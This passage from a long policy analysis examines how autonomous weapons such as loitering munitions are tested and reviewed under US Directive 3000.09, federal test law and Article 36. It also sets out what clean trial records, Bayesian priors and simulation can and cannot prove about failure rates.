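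The 2012 version of the clause on emergent behaviour referred to behaviour "resulting from the effects of complex operational environments". Removing those words extended the duty to more causes, such as a conflict between two pieces of software. But the clause no longer directs testers to the weapon's surroundings, which a cleared range simplifies most.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

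Senior officials who approve a weapon use one list of requirements at the start of development and another before fielding. The development list covers overrun and misidentification separately. Officials must verify that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The fielding list, used when test results would be available, repeats neither requirement. Officials must instead verify that testers assessed the weapon's performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. A careful official would ask about both dangers as part of that check, and the general policy on time and area still applies, but the directive's most explicit checks on these dangers come while the weapon is largely a design.

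The fielding list also requires tests to "assess" performance, but gives no pass mark. Tests must, however, have "demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials can therefore approve a weapon with known weaknesses if they judge the risk acceptable and expect quick repairs. Engineers can fix a fault only once somebody notices it, which in many cases would be after an attack.

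Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking objects, not people, in sudden or massed attacks;
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, an exemption added in 2023;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some jammers.

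A battery like the Patriot, set to fire automatically at missiles approaching a base, would probably fall under the second exemption, even though a largely automatic Patriot produced the best-documented misidentifications. Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing, but the three senior officials do not check that it happened. The rationale for the exemptions is that a defensive battery usually protects a known place against fast objects, and a supervisor can stop it, so its makers can describe its field conditions more narrowly than those of a munition that roams for 40 minutes.

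Two clauses in the directive tie approval to the conditions of use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, target types or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and certification. A munition tested and approved for open desert should not be used in a city under that approval alone. These clauses are the directive's best protection against incomplete tests, because officials can respond to gaps in the evidence by restricting where the weapon is used. How well they work depends on how precisely each approval describes the permitted environment, and the public can seldom see those approvals.

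The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As written, the waiver covers only the review and the rules about it. The duties to test realistically and conduct a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so a weapon with a waiver should still undergo both, but it would reach the field without senior officials having confirmed the results. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last, but these requirements do not include reporting which tests remain undone.

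### Realistic testing in federal law

Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" by typical military users, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A major programme cannot move beyond low-rate production until it has completed such a test and the head of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has reported the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The report must include an opinion on whether the testing was adequate.

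Under the same law, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing. The word "exclusively" means that developers can still use simulation alongside flights on a range.

The law makes production wait for the director's report but does not require the report to be favourable. Even if the director judges the testing inadequate, the secretary can proceed after reading the report. The full procedure also applies mainly to programmes above a certain cost and to others that the test office chooses to oversee, so a cheap loitering munition bought in small batches may fall outside it. Directive 3000.09 partly closes this gap because its testing duties apply whether or not the test office oversees the programme.

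Reports on operational tests normally list the conditions that planners could not reproduce and the conclusions that are weaker as a result. Disclosing a limitation does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Years after the 2003 losses, the test office still listed the Patriot's joint-exercise testing as unfinished, and the batteries had remained in service throughout.

A statement of limitations is most useful to a commander when it is specific. Testers could write, for example, that the munition never flew near moving civilian vehicles and that the monitor ended 6 of 200 sorties, 4 of them during a pursuit. Writing only "Range safety restrictions applied" would give the commander no guidance.

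### When safety forbids the realistic test

Directive 3000.09 contains nothing on range safety. Its many references to safety concern the weapon's design and the rules for handling it. If a range commander refuses to let a munition search for targets near people, the directive does not settle whether the programme should restrict the weapon's use, substitute a simulation or accept the risk. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* makes the related criticism that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

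The officials who sign a weapon's approval should decide what follows when no test method works, because that decision concerns how much risk to impose on soldiers and civilians. A policy document could still leave the choice of methods to engineers, who can choose better ones for a given weapon than lawyers in Washington can, and who already have technical advice in the Department of Defense guidebook.

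Congress has already written a rule of this kind for live-fire tests, which examine how well a vehicle survives enemy weapons and how well a munition destroys its target. Testers must fire at vehicles configured for combat and loaded with the fuel and explosives they would normally carry. The defence secretary can waive full live-fire testing if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead.

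A similar rule for autonomous weapons would be simple to draft. The programme would list each field condition that safety limits kept out of the tests, the behaviour it might trigger and the evidence used in place of a test, and an official would sign for what remained unknown. The directive already requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, but it doesn't require them to document which conditions were left untested.

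The live-fire law would not fill this gap by itself. Its lethality tests show whether a munition destroys a target that testers chose, so an autonomous weapon prone to choosing the wrong target can still pass.

### A smaller test office

The test office has lost much of its capacity to make these judgements. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. In his memo, Hegseth described the cut as removing functions that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated. A year later the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports.

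The armed services have their own testers, so a smaller central office does not necessarily mean fewer test flights. The central office adds independence. A service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to treat an untested condition as unimportant, so somebody outside the service has to be able to disagree. For an autonomous weapon, that person needs to understand the recognition software, the simulation and the monitor's logs well enough to argue the point. A smaller office might manage this for a few high-risk weapons, but it would struggle with many drone programmes whose software changes every week.

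### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, allowed 90 days for updating the directive, until 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules in force. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some requirements may never become public.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires "rigorous" measures including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for such testing, which will be published only "where appropriate". It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The range appears in a paragraph on computing facilities, which suggests something closer to a data centre than to an outdoor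 range with target vehicles.

The memorandum's definitions may matter more than its deadlines. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A good record on a cleared range is evidence of reliability under that range's conditions, but it is poor evidence of robustness because the safety measures keep the weapon away from most of the unusual circumstances that robustness covers. If the Pentagon carries this definition of robustness into the revised directive and applies it to weapons, testers will have to deliberately examine performance outside the intended conditions.

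Senator Gallego, whose letter raised the possibility of shorter testing, also told NOTUS that the department should not start implementing policy "without actually thinking about the consequences". The memorandum doesn't order shorter tests, so the concern is how the Pentagon will respond to the pressure for speed. The annual review that NSPM-11 requires lets officials add what they learn from each year's tests, but a standard that changes every year is also easier to lower without much notice.

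Some proposals for the new text would widen the directive's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A wider scope would catch errors made before a munition is launched, such as a school wrongly listed as a barracks. It would also require testing the whole chain from first detection to strike, which the National Academies found US ranges were not designed to do.

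### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would turn much of the directive into law. It would make the existing review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, it largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

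The draft returns to the firmer language of 2012 by requiring the test office to ensure that autonomous weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A small office can't guarantee that, and neither could the tests of 2012. In practice, the draft would give one named office a legal duty, so that Congress would know whom to question after a failure.

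Other parts of the draft would improve the evidence. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, similar to the "white box" records described earlier. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If programmes reported every takeover by a range's safety monitor as a near miss, the repository would preserve the runs that a summary of successful flights leaves out. Analysts could also use it to link a strange turn on one range to a similar turn on another range by a different weapon with the same software.

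The draft requires means of intervention and a fail-safe that allows manual control. These would help testers as well as commanders, because the weapon's own stop function stays with it in combat and is therefore part of the system under test, unlike a range's termination unit.

Each of these provisions will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the final act. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July. An attempt to bring the Senate version to the floor failed 50 to 46, according to POGO, a watchdog group. In mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, possibly with only the committee's draft from the Senate.

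### Article 36 reviews

International law deals with testing as part of judging whether a weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not.

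The United States reviews new weapons anyway as a matter of policy, and has done so since before the protocol existed. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding, and must address all applicable law, "in particular, the law of war". The Pentagon's general manual on the law of war focuses weapon reviews narrowly on whether a weapon is prohibited outright, inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause needless suffering. Article 36 requires more. Because it refers to "some" circumstances, a review must cover both settings for a weapon that is lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a market.

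The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its 2006 guide to legal reviews that a state should assess a weapon in light of its normal or expected use. Reviewers do not have to consider every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully and would fail a review that counted every misuse against it.

Expected use is harder to define for a weapon that chooses its own targets. For a rifle, it means what soldiers will do, but for a loitering munition it also has to include how the software will respond to wrecks, decoys, ambulances and unfamiliar vehicles. If an army plans to use the munition near towns, encountering a television van with a dish on its roof is part of normal use. An attack on the van would be an error during expected use that reviewers should have considered, not a misuse they could ignore.

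The ICRC guide recommends largely technical evidence. Reviewers should look at the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, the area the weapon affects, and whether users can limit its foreseeable effects to the target and control them in time and space. Lawyers usually can't measure any of this themselves, so their review will lack any evidence the test programme doesn't provide.

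Range tests provide much of what a commander needs to know about an ordinary guided bomb. Testers measure how far the bombs land from the aim point, and the commander combines that figure with knowledge of who is nearby to judge whether a particular attack would endanger them. When software selects the target, it takes over part of that judgement, and the distance from the aim point does not show whether the aim point was lawful.

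The worked example on misidentification shows why data from a cleared range can mislead a reviewer. The munition made no wrong declarations on the range, but more than half of its declarations in a busy city were wrong. The law sets no permitted percentage of wrong declarations, but a reviewer with only the range result cannot tell whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian objects where the army intends to use it. The reviewer needs error rates for those places, or at least for similar objects and surroundings.

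A review can account for such differences by approving a weapon with restrictions, such as use only in areas that civilians have left. This is reasonable if commanders can check the condition before launch and the weapon stays in the area only while the condition holds. If a commander sees an empty village at noon and the munition is still circling at 12:40, civilians may have returned in the meantime.

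### How states carry out the reviews

Article 36 sets no review procedure and does not oblige states to publish their findings. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has found that only a small number of states are known to review weapons systematically. In a 2017 SIPRI report, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen warned that autonomy makes reviews harder, because reviewers need to know how predictably a system will behave, and this is hard to show with the available test methods. They urged lawyers and engineers to work together from early in development. A lawyer can then ask for a particular test, such as a flight past parked ambulances, before the programme has used up its range time.

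The United Kingdom links testing to use more explicitly. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, implements ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The reliability principle requires AI systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits and calls for regular retesting, particularly when a system learns or moves into a new context. So a munition that performed well over Salisbury Plain would need further evidence before the army used it in a port city.

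However, JSP 936 has the same problem as the American directive. Retesting in a new context requires access to that context or a good imitation of it, and safety rules apply wherever the tests take place. British reviewers also do not publish their assessments of individual weapons, so outsiders cannot see how much field evidence they demanded.

A reviewer who lacks the data to judge whether using a weapon in cities would be lawful has not determined that it would be. A state could still argue that it meets Article 36 by making its best determination from whatever evidence exists, and the text gives this some support because it requires a determination without specifying a method. But the state could more easily defend limiting its approval to the conditions that the evidence covers and reviewing the weapon again when the evidence improves.

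### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of such weapons. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

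Those limits would also make testing easier, because testers could safely reproduce a much larger share of the conditions the weapon would face in the field. A munition allowed to attack only radars, for ten minutes, inside a fenced airbase, will encounter far fewer combinations of objects and events than one allowed to attack any military vehicle in a province. The 2023 conclusions set no standard for how realistic the tests should be.

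The group's latest mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would take effect only six months after twenty states had consented to it, and would bind only states that accept it. National policy and existing law will therefore determine what testers have to show for weapons that armed forces are buying now.

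### Two readings of "realistic"

On a strict reading, a realistic test reproduces the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon, and a weapon that has not passed one does not qualify for fielding. The statute supports this reading because it uses the phrase "field test" and does not allow simulation alone, and the directive supports it by requiring adaptive adversaries. Current ranges could not meet this standard for an autonomous weapon intended for populated areas, because range commanders will not release one among civilians and real enemies will not take part in the test.

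Taken literally, the strict reading would have ruled out the thousands of tanks and fighters that Congress has paid for under the same law, because no operational test of either has ever included a real enemy. Legislators must have meant something short of war. Supporters of the strict reading have a good answer, which is that trained people operate tanks and fighters and can make up for some of what the tests left out. A pilot will recognise a hospital convoy even if none appeared in testing, but software may not.

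On a more flexible reading, "realistic" describes the evidence as a whole, and simulation or analysis can supply evidence that range tests cannot. The phrase "sufficient confidence" fits this reading well. The directive also calls for testers to use automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" to check software changes after the initial operational test. The F-35 fighter's operational test is a precedent. It included simulated missions because open-air ranges could not reproduce dense modern air defences.

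A flexible standard could end up requiring nothing. If a developer can use a model to replace any missing condition, and nobody has checked the model against reality, the developer can call almost any test programme realistic. For example, if a company tests its own software on simulated civilians who behave only as its programmers expected, the test cannot show how the software handles unexpected behaviour.

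The texts fit the flexible reading better, but with restrictions its supporters sometimes leave out. Federal law still requires real field tests for the programmes it covers. The directive requires stronger evidence as the potential harm grows and forbids commanders to use a weapon in ways inconsistent with its testing. Together, these rules permit a programme to fill a gap with other evidence if that evidence is good enough for the intended use. Otherwise, the programme should narrow the use.

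The methods described earlier can fill many of the gaps left by live tests on misidentification and some of those on long pursuits, but programmes have no comparable method for escalation. An official who approves a weapon for use near a rival's forces therefore accepts a risk that nobody has measured, and the 2023 directive does not require the official to say so in writing.

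## What a clean test record can prove

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but doesn't specify how much is sufficient. Testers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for a condition they have tried many times without a failure, but not for one they have never tried. Even a small share of untried conditions can therefore largely determine the upper limit on the weapon's overall failure rate.

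### The bound from failure-free trials

If a weapon fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent (one result doesn't affect the odds of the next), the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A weapon that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

After n tests without a failure, testers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate p by setting (1 − p)^n, the probability of a clean record, equal to 0.05. Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A weapon with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing the clean record, so testers say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher. For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

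| Clean trials | Failure rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

One failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Runs that a safety monitor cut short don't count as clean trials.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. The Fire Scout's hours of ordinary flying, for example, were not trials of its lost-contact routine, because the radio link was working.

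For some functions, testers can collect thousands of trials. A seeker on a captive-carry flight can pass 30,000 vehicles without anyone releasing a weapon. Tests of complete attacks can be much rarer. The Pentagon test office's 2005 entry on the Patriot covers five flight tests, and even five flawless ones would show only that the failure rate was below 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After a first flight with the wrong software, the Air Force's Golden Horde programme released ten more bombs on two flights. If all ten worked correctly, the bound is 26 percent. That figure is too low, because bombs released together share the same software, weather and targets. Counting each flight as one trial leaves two clean trials and a bound of 78 percent.

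The Air Force relied on earlier ground tests of the software as well as those flights. A few live shots can show whether ground tests predicted the flight correctly, but they cannot show that the failure rate is low.

### The share that testers cannot try

The 3/n bound applies to the kinds of trial that testers actually ran. Let w be the share of field encounters that safety rules keep off the range, such as an attack run on a military lorry with fleeing civilians in the back. The overall failure rate in the field is then:

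overall rate = (1 − w) × tested rate + w × untested rate

As clean trials accumulate, the upper bound on the tested rate falls towards zero, but the untested rate could still be anything from 0 to 1. The best overall bound that testing alone can give is therefore about (1 − w) × 3/n + w, which never falls below w. The table shows this bound for w = 0.02, where safety rules bar 2 percent of encounters from testing.

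| Clean trials | Bound if testers can try everything | Bound if they cannot try 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2% |

After the first few thousand trials, more testing of the same kind achieves almost nothing. In the earlier example, 2 percent of the 500 vehicles in the area is ten. If the weapon attacked all ten, it would make more than twice as many wrong attacks as correct ones, because it correctly identifies only 4.5 targets on average.

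The 2 percent is an upper bound, not an estimate. The test record is also consistent with the weapon handling every one of those encounters perfectly.

Commanders can lower the ceiling by using the weapon only where such encounters are rarer, and testers can lower it by finding a safe stand-in for the barred condition. For the overall failure rate to be below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate in the barred condition has to be below 0.5 percent, since 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, and the weapon must almost never fail elsewhere. About 600 clean trials with a good stand-in would show that the rate in the barred condition is below 0.5 percent. Testers who have already flown 30,000 ordinary trials would learn far more from those 600 than from another 30,000 ordinary ones.

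This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, and someone also has to estimate w for a war that hasn't happened. If testers could draw their trials at random from real combat, they could skip both steps, because every kind of encounter would turn up in its proper proportion, including kinds nobody had imagined. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that predictions from test data require test cases that are statistically representative of what the software will meet in use. Range safety rules deliberately prevent trials from meeting that condition.

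### The classic papers on very low failure rates

Even when safety limits rule out no tests, proving a very low failure rate by testing can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli showed this for flight computers in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

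Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, then extend that curve to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent over six fixes. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

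Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation is more relevant to weapons than their enormous numbers. Some systems run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote, and designers had assumed that the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which joint failures were about a thousand times more frequent than that assumption implied, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal one. Experiments could disprove the assumption for unreliable programs but never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

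*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the bound for clean trials to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

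Derek Jones objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that nobody has to stop at a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, not whether a fleet already on the road has proved safe. With airliners, for example, regulators can see afterwards that most large types had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

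Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology that protects against the enemy may also be more prone to faults. A loitering munition doesn't need an airliner's failure rate, but if it examines hundreds of objects per mission, it needs a low error rate for each object. If it wrongly declares 1 in 10,000 harmless vehicles a target, and passes 495 of them per mission, it will make a wrong declaration about once in every 20 missions.

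Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can prove about software depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject some readers' view that the 1993 papers set a fixed limit, and say that faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the means of judging each result are correct.

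### What prior belief adds

All these calculations use only the test record, although engineers usually know a good deal about a weapon before its first trial. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. Before testing, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then updates those probabilities as results arrive.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor with no prior knowledge. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this assessor would give a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a 9 percent chance of another 10,000. To claim much more, the assessor needs strong prior beliefs and good grounds for them.

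Few people can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one or two beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion from all the priors that fit them. An assessor who begins 90 percent confident that self-driving cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe. One who begins 10 percent confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

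In that example both assessors will eventually agree, because each mile provides evidence about the failure they fear. They may never agree about a condition that testers have never tried. Suppose a munition might have a fault that makes it attack 30 percent of the television vans it meets but affects nothing else. Three reviewers start with different beliefs about whether the fault exists.

| Belief in the fault beforehand | After 30,000 clean trials without a van | After 10 clean trials with a van |
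|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% |

The middle column repeats the first because a faulty munition and a sound one are equally likely to pass a test with no vans. Passing ten trials with a van changes every reviewer's estimate, since a faulty munition would pass all ten only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7^10). If vans make up 2 percent of encounters, then before the van trials the first reviewer expects wrong attacks in 0.3 percent of all encounters and the third expects them in 0.006 percent. This fiftyfold difference comes entirely from what they believed before testing.

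A strong prior can be legitimate. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, without relying on the vehicle's machine-learned parts. A munition's boundary check might qualify, but no comparably simple check can verify that a lorry contains no civilians.

### Trials that resemble one another

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team flies 300 clean sorties but uses only ten set-ups, each repeated 30 times with the same truck on the same road. If the set-up decides the outcome, the team effectively has ten trials, and the bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

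Software failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe two reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A system's surroundings can lead it into inputs that it handles badly and keep it there for a while, or a first error can corrupt the software's memory and make the next error more likely. In a companion paper on a nuclear plant's protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

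Doubt about independence can make a longer clean record less convincing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest justifiable confidence that a classifier's failure rate was below 1 percent. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, that confidence rose at first as clean results accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the software is reliable or that conditions have been easy throughout. An assessor who cannot rule out easy conditions has to give that explanation more weight as the run gets longer.

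These are worst-case results, and a reasonable assessor would often be more confident. They are still a good reason to vary the test flights. Thirty sorties in thirty different places, with different weather and vehicles, may be better evidence than 300 over one valley. But even varied flights over a cleared range don't test the weapon against whatever staff removed from the range.

Salako and Muhammad also found that a test record can support far too optimistic a conclusion if it combines different kinds of failure, such as missing a real target and attacking a bus. In one of their calculations, an assessor who tracked two kinds of error separately needed about a thousand times as many clean results after a first failure as one who combined them.

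### Software updates

Every bound so far applies to a weapon that does not change during testing. If a team spreads 300 clean sorties over 30 weekly software versions, the current version has flown only ten of them. The bound is 1 percent if all 300 sorties count, but 26 percent if only the latest ten do.

The first figure is right if the updates changed nothing that matters, and the second if old results are no evidence about the new version. The right figure is usually somewhere between, but fixes can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. A clean record may therefore provide the least evidence of safety just after engineers have repaired a dangerous fault.

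Repairs also bring smaller gains as testing goes on, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had grown to 70.

Engineers can keep more of the old test results valid after an update by limiting what the update can affect. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest. With that separation, a change to the map display should leave the target-recognition results valid. But retraining the recognition network can invalidate them, because it can change the response to any object, including those the old network handled well.

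### Carrying results into untested conditions

Engineers can reasonably reply that nobody tests everything. They can usually predict a bomb's path correctly in a wind it never flew in. On this view, analysis can extend results from the test range to the field, and treating the failure rate in untested conditions as if it might be 100 percent ignores most of what engineers know.

The reply is sound where the physics is well understood. If a munition flies steadily in gusts of 10 and 20 metres a second, it will very probably do so at 15. This reasoning assumes continuity, where a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software normally lacks continuity because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress has grown too large. Recognition networks are a mixed case. In Shaya's radar experiments,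 the effect of viewing angle was fairly steady, so an analyst could extrapolate from it, but no one could have predicted from the results in familiar scenes how far accuracy fell in new ones.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) show how to apply evidence from one context to another while stating the assumption this requires. In their numerical example, a self-driving car has a clean record in winter, and an assessor wants to know whether it is safe in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse, because difficult situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. With 200 clean summer trials, the guaranteed confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises it to 89.9 percent, about the same gain as 120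 more clean summer trials would give. Further winter trials add very little.

A weapon moving from a cleared range to a battlefield goes from easier conditions to harder ones, so an assessor would struggle to justify assuming that the new conditions are no worse. The assessor needs to assume instead that no new kind of failure appears in the field and that the known kinds become more frequent by no more than some stated factor.

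The overall bound can depend almost entirely on that factor. The weapon with 30,000 clean trials and 2 percent of encounters barred had an overall bound of 2.01 percent. If an analyst assumes that the untested failure rate is at most ten times the tested one, the bound falls to about 0.012 percent without any new trials.

The analyst might be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for this cautiously by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If there is a 10 percent chance that it is false, the untested encounters add 0.1 × 2 percent, or 0.2 percent, to the expected failure rate. That is about 17 times the 0.012 percent the analyst hoped to claim, and more flights over the cleared range would not reduce it.

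## What simulation can add, and where it stops

No range commander will let a munition dive on a lorry full of fleeing civilians, but engineers can simulate that dive a million times. The results are evidence about the real weapon only if the simulated munition, lorry and civilians behave enough like real ones. Engineers normally check this by comparing the simulation with live tests, which they can't do for conditions that safety rules forbid.

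### From software to flight

Simulated tests differ in how much of the real weapon they use. In a pure software simulation, a computer models the munition, its sensors, the ground and everyone on it. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends running the weapon's actual software inside this model where practical. An imitation of that software might not have the same faults.

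Simulation can cover far more situations than test flights can. The guidebook estimates that combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily number in the billions or trillions. But some decision software runs properly only in real time, so a million one-minute scenarios would take nearly two years on one computer, or about 17 hours on a thousand.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the weapon's real computer sits on a bench while a simulator feeds it signals. Sometimes the test also includes the real seeker, pointed at a projected scene. These tests can reveal timing and wiring faults that a software model leaves out. Air Force engineers ran one to check the corrected Golden Horde software before the second flight.

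Live-virtual-constructive testing goes further and puts the real vehicle in the air. It combines real equipment ("live"), people in simulators ("virtual") and computer-generated forces ("constructive") in one scenario. The usual advice is to start with mostly computer-generated elements and add real ones as the weapon matures. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017), in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, illustrate the appeal by asking whether a test of a drone that has to avoid a college student in a hang glider should use an actual student.

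### A real drone and a virtual bus

Suppose testers want to know whether a drone will call off an attack when a bus drives up beside its target. They clear a valley, launch the drone, and simulate every other vehicle on a computer on the ground.

| Step | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone circles over the valley | Aircraft, wind, camera, empty road | Nothing |
| 2. A radar truck drives along the road, followed by a bus | Nothing | Truck, bus, passengers |
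| 3. The ground computer works out what the drone could see | The drone's position and camera direction | The view of each vehicle |
| 4. The drone receives two tracks, labelled "radar truck" and "bus" | Radio link, onboard computer | Detection and recognition |
| 5. The drone decides whether to attack | Decision software | The objects it decides about |
| 6. The drone dives and pulls up | Flight, safety monitor | Weapon release |
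| 7. The truck explodes, passengers run and an enemy crew fires back | The drone's next decision | Explosion, people, enemy |

If the drone attacks with the bus ten metres from the truck, the testers have found a real fault in its decision software. They can also watch what the drone does after the explosion, which they can't do in a test with an inert round.

The weak point is step 4. A track is a finished report of what one object is, where it is and how it is moving. The bus's true identity is already in the simulator's data, so the simulator labels it correctly. As with TACE, the camera never films the virtual vehicles, so the recognition software has no chance to mistake the bus for a radar truck.

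Testers can make the simulator swap labels now and then to see what the drone does after a mistake. But they choose the error rate themselves. If they swap one label in 1,000, they will find about one wrong label in 1,000, however often the real camera and recognition software would have made a mistake.

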